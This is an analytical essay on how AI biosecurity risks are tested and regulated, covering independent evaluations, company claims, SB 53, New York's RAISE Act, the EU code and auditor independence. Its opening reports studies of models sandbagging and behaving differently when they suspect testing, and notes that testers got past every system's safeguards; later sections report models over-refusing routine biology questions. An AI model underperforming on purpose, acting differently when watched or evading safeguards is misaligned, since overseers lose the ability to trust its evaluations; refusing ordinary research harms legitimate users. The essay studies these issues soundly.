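AI models increasingly suspect when they are being tested, which is a problem for governments and independent testers as well as the companies. A model that suspects a test could sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The AI Security Institute found that some models can sandbag when a tester tells them to, and can even limit it to dangerous subjects while performing normally on harmless ones. As of December 2025, it had not detected a model sandbagging without being told to.

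The institute tried two methods of detecting sandbagging: reading the model's answers and written reasoning, and looking for signs of it in the model's internal activity. With small models, the second method worked on both easy and hard tasks, while the first became less accurate as tasks got harder. With a larger model on a complicated task, both became less accurate. Detection is difficult partly because a model failing on purpose can look much like one making an honest mistake. Most outside testers can't examine a model's internal activity, so they can use only the first method.

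Sandbagging would affect reassuring results more than alarming ones, because a model can hide what it knows but can't fake correct answers to hard questions. The high virology scores therefore remain good evidence. A low score on a test of whether a model could help a team of experts is weaker evidence, and decisions about the newest models depend on tests of this kind.

A model could also look safer than it is if it refuses dangerous requests because of signs that it is being tested. Its refusals in the test may then not predict how it responds to an ordinary user.

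This problem probably affects experiments with people less, because a novice's confused message about a cloudy dish looks more like ordinary use than a multiple-choice virology question does. That is another reason to pay for an occasional laboratory trial, even though it takes far longer than a benchmark.

### Which claims hold up?

Independent tests support the claim that leading models beat experts on difficult written questions, including questions about practical laboratory problems. They also support the broader finding of Anthropic's trial of written plans, that a model can help novices a lot with written work. Nobody outside the company has published a repeat of that trial, so its 2.53-fold figure remains unchecked.

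Independent tests also support the companies' claim that their safeguards have improved. For two systems released six months apart, the AI Security Institute's experts needed about ten minutes to get past the older system's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the newer one's. But they have found a general way past the safeguards of every system they have tested, so stronger safeguards slow down a skilled attacker without necessarily stopping one. The improvement was also uneven, and simple methods that anyone could find online still worked on some recent systems.

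None of these studies contradicts a developer's published biology score, but few of them ran the same test on the same version of a model. The results conflict more with the common inference that a model that scores higher than virologists on an exam must make novices much more capable in a laboratory. Active Site's participants had access to Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had considered uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable. The upper end of the trial's range was 2.62 for a typical laboratory task and either 2.62 or 2.35 for completing the core tasks, depending on the method. By Anthropic's standard, Opus 4 probably did not give novices unacceptable uplift in the laboratory.

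That doesn't make Anthropic's decision to add stronger safeguards wrong, since the trial finished three months after the model's release. The trial also didn't cover planning an attack, where written help may matter more. But an official who took those safeguards as proof that Opus 4 could turn novices into capable laboratory workers would have been mistaken.

The developers' most important claims are now the ones that have been checked least. Developers say that their newest models still can't replace the rare experts a weapons team would need, but no published independent trial has measured how much those models help experts in a laboratory. SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 provides only indirect evidence. It found that the model tended to give general advice but withhold details, which probably limits its value to novices, though the advice could still help an experienced scientist who needs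 a direction more than instructions. SecureBio called the model's potential to help experts plan "a critical biosecurity consideration", but it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get past the refusals.

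## Did the dependence bias what governments concluded?

Companies might mislead officials by playing down danger to release their products, or by exaggerating it to attract attention or win favourable rules. Even honest reports could skew officials' view of the risk, because companies' tests cover chatbot answers better than laboratory work or specialised biological tools. Critics have made all three accusations, sometimes about the same company in the same year.

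### Do companies understate the danger?

Companies that were playing down danger would probably raise their thresholds as their models approached them, and weaken their safeguards when customers complained. Anthropic has done some of both.

The strongest evidence is a change in the wording of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same finding could well have put them over the threshold.

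There is a case for the new wording, since "significantly help" is vague and expertise may be what a weapons team most lacks. But an official who tracked only whether each model was "below the threshold" would have missed the change. Anthropic was also slow to say what the next level would require. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that when the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it still hadn't officially defined its ASL-4 safeguards. It had originally promised to do so by the time a model reached ASL-3, which happened in May 2025.

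Customers have had some influence too. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how Anthropic, while preparing to go public, updated Fable and Mythos to address complaints about cost, data sharing and needless refusals. As part of this, it offered fewer interruptions to biology questions. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned the same month and said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". His complaint was about the race to superintelligence, not biology tests.

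The evidence on the other side is that Anthropic's biology safeguards have hurt its own product. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The blocks also made the model look worse in public comparisons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions when an older Claude model was allowed to answer the ones it refused. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 56% and it dropped from second place to 94th.

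Biosecurity restrictions also burdened working scientists. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models a routine research question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick, an expert on the subject, scored the best answers at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The whole exercise cost $4.59. It covered only one question, which Quick both wrote and graded, but the results give biologists an understandable reason to switch to other models.

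Anthropic blocked most of biology in Fable 5, which a company trying to hide biological danger would be unlikely to do. But the blocks also had a commercial benefit, because Anthropic explains that waiting for better filters would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Biologists got a worse product so that other users could have the model sooner. The record therefore counts against the charge that companies conceal danger to avoid adding safeguards. It fits a milder charge, that companies admit the danger but prefer thresholds and safeguards that keep the product on sale.

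Evidence can also be poor without being biased. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme against its overseers, but attributed them to the state of the field, not to that company. The same distinction applies to biosecurity testing. Small trials and rushed testing produce errors in both directions, even at a company with no commercial interest in the results. To show bias, a critic needs to show that the errors are mostly in one direction.

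### Do they exaggerate it?

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, then the White House AI czar under President Trump. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By regulatory capture he meant using fear to get rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Amodei rejected the charge, and the technology investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

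Sacks made the accusation again in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public. Small (2026) reports that critics dismissed the company's warnings about the model as marketing. By August Sacks had left his post, but he still argued that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. He said models would wait for approval while China raced ahead (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

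Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist and champion of open models, has said much the same. The Decoder reports that, in a dispute about a cyberattack, he accused Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open-source competitors. He addressed biology in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes. He mentioned the fear that someone might get a recipe for a biological weapon and said such dangers were "very widely overstated". He compared restricting AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the 15th century. LeCun has his own interest in the outcome, since he is promoting an international project to build an open model.

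In these remarks neither man pointed to a biology result that Anthropic had inflated. An earlier essay, *Propaganda or Science*, came closer. It checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that favoured banning powerful open-source language models, and found that the best evidence was statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. This is a good objection to relying on the statements, even if everyone at Anthropic was honest, but the statements may still be true.

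If companies were exaggerating, outside tests should find less danger than the companies claim. So far, independent testers have confirmed what companies say about their models' knowledge but have not found a large uplift in the laboratory. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", including capabilities the person could find nowhere else. No published laboratory trial has tested that claim, so it could be exaggerated, accurate or even understated.

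Anthropic and OpenAI have also damped down alarm, which one would not expect of companies that profit from it. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its September misuse report, wrote that it did not take its five cases as evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude. OpenAI's 2024 trial is an even clearer example, because opponents of regulation found it useful. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, cited the trial's finding of "at most a mild uplift" to argue that early proposals for regulation had been premature. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* listed OpenAI's experts among those who thought the models of the time did not raise the risk.

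The blocked biology queries are also evidence against this charge, because a frightening blog post would have been a much easier way to get attention. That evidence isn't conclusive, since restricting a model can also be good publicity, as it was with Mythos.

Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the laws it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, he wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" on them. He wants compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, both open and closed.

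This is a better answer to start-ups than to open-model developers. Suppose a compulsory test finds that a closed model and an open model are equally dangerous. The closed model's developer can add filters and start selling it. Users can remove filters from an open model, so its developer might be unable to release it at all. A rule that treats both the same would therefore tend to help companies like Anthropic. It might still be a good rule, because the open model would be harder to control. A company can benefit from a policy without having distorted the evidence for it, and there is much better public evidence of the benefit than of the distortion.

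### Has company evidence drawn attention to the wrong danger?

The third accusation could be true even if nobody acted in bad faith. If it were, testing would concentrate on novices using chatbots, specialised tools would get less scrutiny, and people who started from biology would rank the dangers differently from people who started from system cards.

A Danish government assessment from June 2026 ranks the risks from novices and skilled people differently. Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, reports that Denmark's biosecurity centre saw AI giving only a limited advantage to people without professional training but a significant one to competent people, above all when it is part of specialised research tools. Sørensen thinks novices get so much attention because they are easy to test.

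Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Most tests stop before the operational side of an attack, which begins after someone has produced a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that this stage was less well understood.

Other experts still emphasize access. A 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center says the most immediate risk is that language models and open biological tools will lower barriers. Bettelheim and Owens also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who named lower barriers for less skilled actors and states as AI's chief threat. The survey can't show whether the experts reached that view independently or absorbed it partly from years of company warnings.

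The neglect of specialised tools is easier to document. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues argued in *AI and biosecurity* (*Science*, 2024) that voluntary testing of advanced biological models would not be enough, because academics were under pressure to publish quickly, developers often lacked biosecurity expertise, and there was no standard way to assess the risk. They wanted a US agency to have the power to evaluate a narrow class of these models before release and impose safeguards.

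Their example was Evo, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, then published the weights. Within weeks, other scientists had retrained it on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a harmless family, but the episode showed how easily someone could undo the precaution. Officials could have missed it even if they had read every chatbot's system card.

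Two years later, researchers were still complaining that developers often release biological models without a basic safety assessment, according to Bettelheim and Owens. More than 100 scientists have also endorsed controls on some infectious-disease data, which Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares to the rules for sensitive health records. Owens' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises RAND's August 2026 plan for preventing AI-enabled attacks. The plan's nine measures include protecting biological tools and datasets, and disrupting access to materials.

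The AI companies are harder to blame for this neglect. Hart (2026) reports that their chief executives wrote to Congress in June 2026 to ask for rules on firms that sell synthetic genetic material. Those rules would cover a physical step, which makes them an unlikely request from companies trying to keep attention on chatbots. The federal screening framework stalled because the Trump administration missed its own deadline for replacing it, not because system cards drew attention away from it.

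Independent testers have the same habits. SecureBio, Active Site and the AI Security Institute have put a lot of work into general-purpose chatbots, although the institute has lately studied specialised tools as well. Biological testing is difficult. OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’* contrasts it with cybersecurity testing, which people can do entirely on computers. A government with plenty of money and no ties to industry would probably also begin with written questions.

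This charge has the best support of the three. But it applies to the whole field of testing, and replacing company testers with government ones would not fix it. David Manheim, a risk researcher, told Transformer that the vast majority of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

### How far should an official trust an interested source?

Officials can use a company's statement without first deciding whether the company is honest. They only need to estimate how often a company like this would make the same statement if the model were dangerous, and how often if it were not.

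Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Its cautious developer says "we cannot rule out danger" about 90% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones. Out of 100 such models, 20 are dangerous, and 18 of those get the warning. So do 40 of the 80 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 58 warnings are correct, so a warning should raise the official's estimate from 20% to 31% (18 ÷ 58).

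Other reporting habits give very different answers. All the rates in the table are invented.

| Developer's habit | Warns if dangerous | Warns if harmless | Official's estimate after a warning | Official's estimate after "we rule it out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Reluctant to warn | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |
| Alarmist | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Accurate | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

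A reluctant company's warning is the most alarming in the table because that company rarely gives one without cause. An alarmist company's warning provides almost no information. An official who knows a company's habit can correct for it, so bias does the most damage when the official misjudges the habit. After a warning from a reluctant company, an official who mistakes it for a cautious one will estimate 31% when the right answer is 71%.

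The official usually won't know whether a developer is cautious or reluctant. If both are equally likely, the estimate after a warning should be 39%, well below 51%, the midpoint of 31% and 71%. Cautious developers give more warnings, so a warning is a sign that the developer is cautious.

A second company's warning helps only if it rests on separate evidence. If two cautious companies independently warned about equally capable models, the official's estimated probability that the models are dangerous would be 45%. This assumes that the models are either both dangerous or both harmless. The second warning should count for less if both companies relied on the same benchmark.

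More honest reporting can also make a warning less informative. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If so, an honest company should say it "cannot rule out" such a capability in nearly every strong model, dangerous or not, and officials would learn almost nothing from the warning. They would have to look at the scores and the control groups instead.

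Nobody has measured the real rates for any company. To do so, researchers would need to know which past models were truly dangerous, and there is no agreed list.

### From biased evidence to biased policy

Even with a perfect estimate, the official must weigh how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the official believes that leaving a dangerous model unrestricted would be nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one. The official should then restrict any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. The official already put the chance at 20%, so the cautious company's warning doesn't change the decision. Only a reassurance could change it, by lowering the estimate to 5%, so this official's concern should be false reassurance.

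If the ratio is only two to one, the threshold is 33%. The cautious company's warning, at 31%, falls just short, while the reluctant company's warning easily passes it. Two officials can therefore read the same system card, believe it equally and choose opposite policies without either of them being biased. Neither policy would show that the card was biased.

American policy has changed direction several times while the companies' message on biology stayed broadly the same. Trump ended Biden's requirement that companies report biology results, and when his administration turned to testing in June 2026, its order was about hacking. If company evidence had controlled policy, biology would presumably have been a higher priority.

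Officials have also introduced distortions of their own, as Senators Blumenthal and Ossoff did when they repeated warnings without the qualifications attached to them.

Analysts can use company evidence without treating it as certain. Before a September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, drew on Anthropic's and Google's misuse reports in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. He urges the two presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons "if the reports from AI companies are correct". He also warns that someone's use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about their intent.

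No published study has measured whether relying on company results made governments more worried about biological risks, less worried, or worried about the wrong ones. Comparing Britain with a country that has no testers wouldn't answer this, because the two would differ in too many other ways. The narrower question of what sways outside testers is also open, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research on when, why and how evaluators lose their impartiality.

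Both kinds of bias could be studied. Outside testers could repeat many company tests on the same model versions and count how many differences go in each direction. To study bias in policy, researchers could show officials identical biology results, tell some that the results came from the developer and others that they came from a government laboratory, and compare the two groups' recommendations.

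## Can disclosure laws and outside auditors replace trust in the companies?

American law mainly requires frontier developers to publish what they find when they test their own models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers to use outside testers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and evaluate it, which no American agency has the power to do.

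### California's SB 53

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires these large developers to:

- publish a safety framework, which explains how they set and assess capability thresholds, and comply with it
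- publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, no later than the release of a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury

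A developer can publish its risk summaries in a system card. The law bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

The law addresses some of the failures of 2025. Google published its fuller safety evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro more than a month after releasing the model, and xAI did not make clear whether it had run any biology tests. A large developer that did either today would probably be breaking the law, whatever its test results. California officials should also receive summaries covering internal models such as Anthropic's "Model 2" within a few months, though the public has no right to see those summaries.

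SB 53 does not require any particular biology test. A developer has to describe its approach to using third parties, but the law does not require any outside testing. The law also leaves out most specialised biological tools, which aren't general-purpose and usually take far less computing power to train than the models it covers.

The definitions narrow the duties further. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model can create such a risk by giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon, but the law excludes information that people could find in much the same form without a model. The exclusion is sensible, since uplift means the help a model adds beyond other sources, but it also means that what a company has to disclose depends partly on its own uplift tests.

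Critical safety incidents are mostly events that have already hurt someone. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers would probably not have counted as one unless it had led to harm. An alarming test result doesn't count either.

An earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The analysis lists them among the concessions legislators made to address opposition. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Excluding contractors matters in biology, where developers often pay outside firms to write questions,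 recruit participants and mark answers.

The remaining oversight depends heavily on the companies' own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks they assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors. They also point out that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by making fewer or vaguer promises.

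SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Officials could now expect a company to explain an edit like Anthropic's change from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute".

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies much of California's law, including the size thresholds and the public summaries of test results, but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of California's 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

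New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, and large developers must share the cost. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that the department can consider further reporting requirements. For example, the department could ask for the details that the STREAM standard recommends, without a new law.

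The bill originally required large developers to hire third-party auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general. An early amendment removed the auditing requirement. The version that passed the legislature still prohibited developers from releasing a model if they determined that it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed in negotiations before she signed the bill. The ban would have been weaker than it sounds because developers would have judged the risk themselves.

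Both states therefore require companies to disclose their tests, but not to have an outsider check them. Federal law can also override SB 53, so even its disclosure requirements may not last.

### The EU code and the Commission's own tests

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least "the state of the art" to manage the most serious risks.

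A signatory to the Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report covers the risks, the safeguards and any external evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This gives European officials more to read than a system card, although the public may not see the report.

The code is also the only one of these three sets of rules that requires outside testing. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model unless they can show that it is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the code, or they can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

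In biology, a company could plausibly claim either exemption for the models that most need an outside test. The exemption for similar safety depends partly on similar benchmark scores, and strong models score nearly the same on the best-known biology benchmarks. The other exemption could apply because qualified evaluators are scarce.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to go beyond the code by demanding information, obtaining a model for evaluation, ordering safeguards and imposing fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

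The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission would evaluate a model. It can ask for any access that the company's own employees have, including to the source code and weights. The company must remove technical constraints that would materially hinder the evaluation, which should mean supplying an unrestricted version where the tests require one. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. UK AISI and CAISI have none of these powers.

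The Commission can also make a developer stop logging what the Commission's testers do. Otherwise, a company could collect the testers' secret questions when it runs the model for them, and might train its next model on the answers. But logs also help a company notice when someone steals a model or misuses an unrestricted version.

It is less clear whether the AI Office could do a good biology evaluation. The European Commission says on its AI Act help page that the office has the "structures and competencies" to use its powers, but mentions no biologists or laboratories. The office can hire outside experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them or appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel.

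When it judges whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. That is a sound rule, but the people with the most experience testing frontier models in biology have usually gained it by working with the companies. A university virologist may have no such ties but may also not know how to elicit a model's full capabilities. The Commission will probably have to accept some of these conflicts, which it can do because a past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

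With outside help, the office could probably test models with private questions and expert red-teaming. A laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's would be much harder to organise. The Commission describes discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. European officials can demand an evaluation when they distrust a company, but they don't routinely test every model before its release.

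### The White House Accord, Virginia and Congress

The Trump administration has chosen outside auditors over compulsory government tests. The president and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Panjabi describes it as a voluntary agreement that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight, and covers biosecurity among other risks. He objects that companies still largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

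On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to hire their auditors before the standards are ready. An auditor of internal controls could also do a thorough job without testing a model. It might confirm that a company ran its biology tests and followed its own policy without assessing whether the tests were any good.

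Virginia is considering another voluntary system. SecureBio reports that a 2026 law required the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study "independent verification organisations". Developers would submit their models to these expert bodies, which would give a seal of approval to models that met the safety benchmarks. A seal might help a business choose between products, but it would be less useful to an official who needs to know how much a model helps a novice. A developer that expected to fail could also choose not to submit its model.

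Congress has debated stronger measures. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who questioned Amodei at the 2023 hearing, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy, require developers of the most powerful models to take part before release, and impose fines of at least $1 million a day on those that refused. The department would suit biological testing because it runs the national laboratories.

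Other federal bills on AI and biosecurity would require much less. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes one that passed the House in 2025 and would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess how terrorists use generative AI. The bill would not require any company to hand over a model. By August 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI and biosecurity.

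| Arrangement | Does an outsider have to test? | Who picks the outsider? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | The developer, if it uses one | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | No | The developer, if it uses one | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code | Yes, with two exemptions | The developer | None for leaving the code; AI Act fines still apply |
| Commission evaluation | Yes, when the Commission orders one | The Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
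| White House Accord | An audit, with or without new tests | The developer | None; the Accord is voluntary |

### What makes a check independent?

The developer chooses the outside auditor in every arrangement in the table except the Commission's own evaluations. Two older cases, one from chemical safety and one from aviation, suggest how much it matters who chooses the auditor and what else a good outside check needs.

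#### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was one of the largest safety-testing companies in the United States in the early 1970s. Drug and pesticide makers paid it to test their products on animals, then sent its reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other regulators. Officials relied on these reports much as they now rely on system cards.

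In 1976 an FDA scientist, Adrian Gross, became suspicious of one of the company's rat studies. When investigators compared its reports with the underlying records, they found that staff had invented results and quietly replaced dead animals with new ones. Federal reviewers eventually rejected about seven in ten of the studies they audited, and a jury convicted three former executives in 1983.

The FDA issued rules for "good laboratory practice" in 1978. They require a laboratory to write its plan before a study begins, keep the raw data afterwards, and have a quality assurance unit separate from the people running the study. The FDA can inspect laboratories, and it won't consider a study from one that refuses inspection.

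Under the rules, manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratories that test their products. The FDA in effect decided to accept this conflict of interest as long as its inspectors could see everything.

A law could require developers to write down their test plans and thresholds in advance, and to keep every transcript, prompt and mark sheet for inspectors. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but not all the raw data behind a test. An inspector with the records of Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial could have found the maximum score in minutes.

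Developers would also have to preserve the exact version of the model they tested, because they often change models and filters before and after release, whereas rats and tissue slides stay the same.

The comparison has limits. Good laboratory practice mainly ensures that a study happened as its report describes, and no one has shown that an AI company invented a biology result. Inspectors could confirm that a company reported a multiple-choice test accurately even if the test had little to do with making a weapon. The FDA also knew fairly well which animal studies it wanted, while biosecurity experts still disagree about what to measure.

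#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. These employees act for the FAA when they approve a design, but the manufacturer pays them. The FAA relies on them because it lacks the staff to do everything itself and because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best.

On the 737 MAX, Boeing added flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing made it more powerful during development. Important FAA officials did not know the full extent of that change. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. A House committee that investigated the crashes cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who also did certification work on the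 FAA's behalf, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

Boeing's delegates had the access and expertise that outside testers of AI often lack, but they worked for Boeing. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who could serve as a delegate and limited the agency's freedom to delegate decisions on new safety-critical features it had not examined.

AI developers have even more freedom than Boeing had, because the FAA wrote the standards that Boeing's aircraft had to meet. In biology, a developer sets the threshold, designs the test and judges the result. The FAA could also ground the MAX, and did so for 20 months. No comparable law lets American officials withdraw a model that fails a biology test, although they used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market for 18 days.

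Aviation engineers can use decades of accident records to check whether a safety test predicts what happens in flight. AI has no such record for biological attacks, so even a completely independent tester couldn't compare its predictions with real cases. This also makes AI harder to regulate than aviation.

#### What an official should ask for

How an auditor gets paid matters, though probably less than who can choose or dismiss it. The Belfer Center warns that auditors who depend on the companies they assess could repeat the failures of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. New York funds its new office in a better way, because the companies pay but a public body decides how to spend the money.

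The auditor also needs the raw data, as the Industrial Bio-Test case showed, and should be able to choose what to check without warning. Suppose a company reports ten biology tests for each new model and has misreported one of them. An inspector who reruns two at random has a 20% chance of finding the bad result. If the company does this for five releases in a row, the chance of catching it at least once is 67% (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). If the company knows which two tests the inspector will pick, it can make sure those two are sound.

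A small agency could afford checks like these because rerunning a finished benchmark costs little. Repeating a trial with people is much more expensive, so a regulator might inspect the records of most trials and pay to repeat only a few.

Secret questions help too, because a company can't prepare for them. A second evaluator with a security clearance could review the quality of the questions, so that officials wouldn't depend on one group of question writers.

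### Proposals and objections

The Belfer Center wants the government to license private auditors. Officials would set the safety goals, and the auditors would test models, set requirements and fine developers that broke them. Developers would have to pay for the service but could not choose their auditor or pay it directly. The idea adapts a proposal by the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and its details deserve close scrutiny because Clark co-founded Anthropic, an AI developer. The ban on developers choosing their auditors is important because auditors would otherwise compete to please them.

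A later report, the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, would give government a larger role. It recommends compulsory biosecurity evaluations before release and suggests that a federal body such as CAISI set the standards. Companies that arranged independent audits could get tax credits, an advantage in government purchasing or some protection from lawsuits.

SecureBio would start by requiring independent biology tests for any model that the government buys or uses. It also wants legal protection for developers that submit to testing and fix what the testers find. The government could probably impose the testing requirement quickly, since it would be acting as a customer. SecureBio builds biology tests and would benefit from a rule that required more of them, but its work also shows that outside testing can help. Its testers found the flaw in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra before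 release.

If a company could earn legal protection by passing an easy test, the public would lose the right to sue and gain very little safety. The protection should depend on a test the company did not choose, and it shouldn't cover a company that hid a result.

The Federation of American Scientists wants to use federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres would be independent of the developers but not of the agencies that fund them, and those agencies would still make the final decision. That might be a problem if an administration wanted a reassuring answer.

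#### Cost and delay

The money would be fairly easy to raise. A levy of $5 million a year on each of the six companies that agreed to hire auditors would bring in $30 million, three times CAISI's present budget. That would pay for two laboratory trials a year at Active Site's price and leave $26.2 million. The levy would be 1% of revenue for a company that just met the states' $500 million revenue threshold.

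A fixed fee would be harder on smaller developers, and critics such as David Sacks argue that complicated rules favour large companies. The Belfer Center answers that requirements should grow with a model's capabilities and the risks of releasing it. This would resolve most of the objection for start-ups with modest models. A small company whose model is as dangerous as a large company's would get no relief, but it should probably face the same tests.

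Delay is a more serious drawback. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another assessor would add time, though it expects the research centres' existing contracts, staff and secure facilities to keep the delay manageable. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days, which suggests that a short outside test can fit into a launch schedule. Laboratory trials take too long for that, so regulators would have to run them on a separate timetable, much as METR proposes.

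#### Secrecy and scarce experts

Trade secrets and information hazards are good reasons to limit who sees the raw data, but not to keep it from every outsider, since research centres and government laboratories already handle classified work. The public would still have to trust the auditor's conclusion, but an auditor appointed by a regulator would have less reason to slant it than the developer does.

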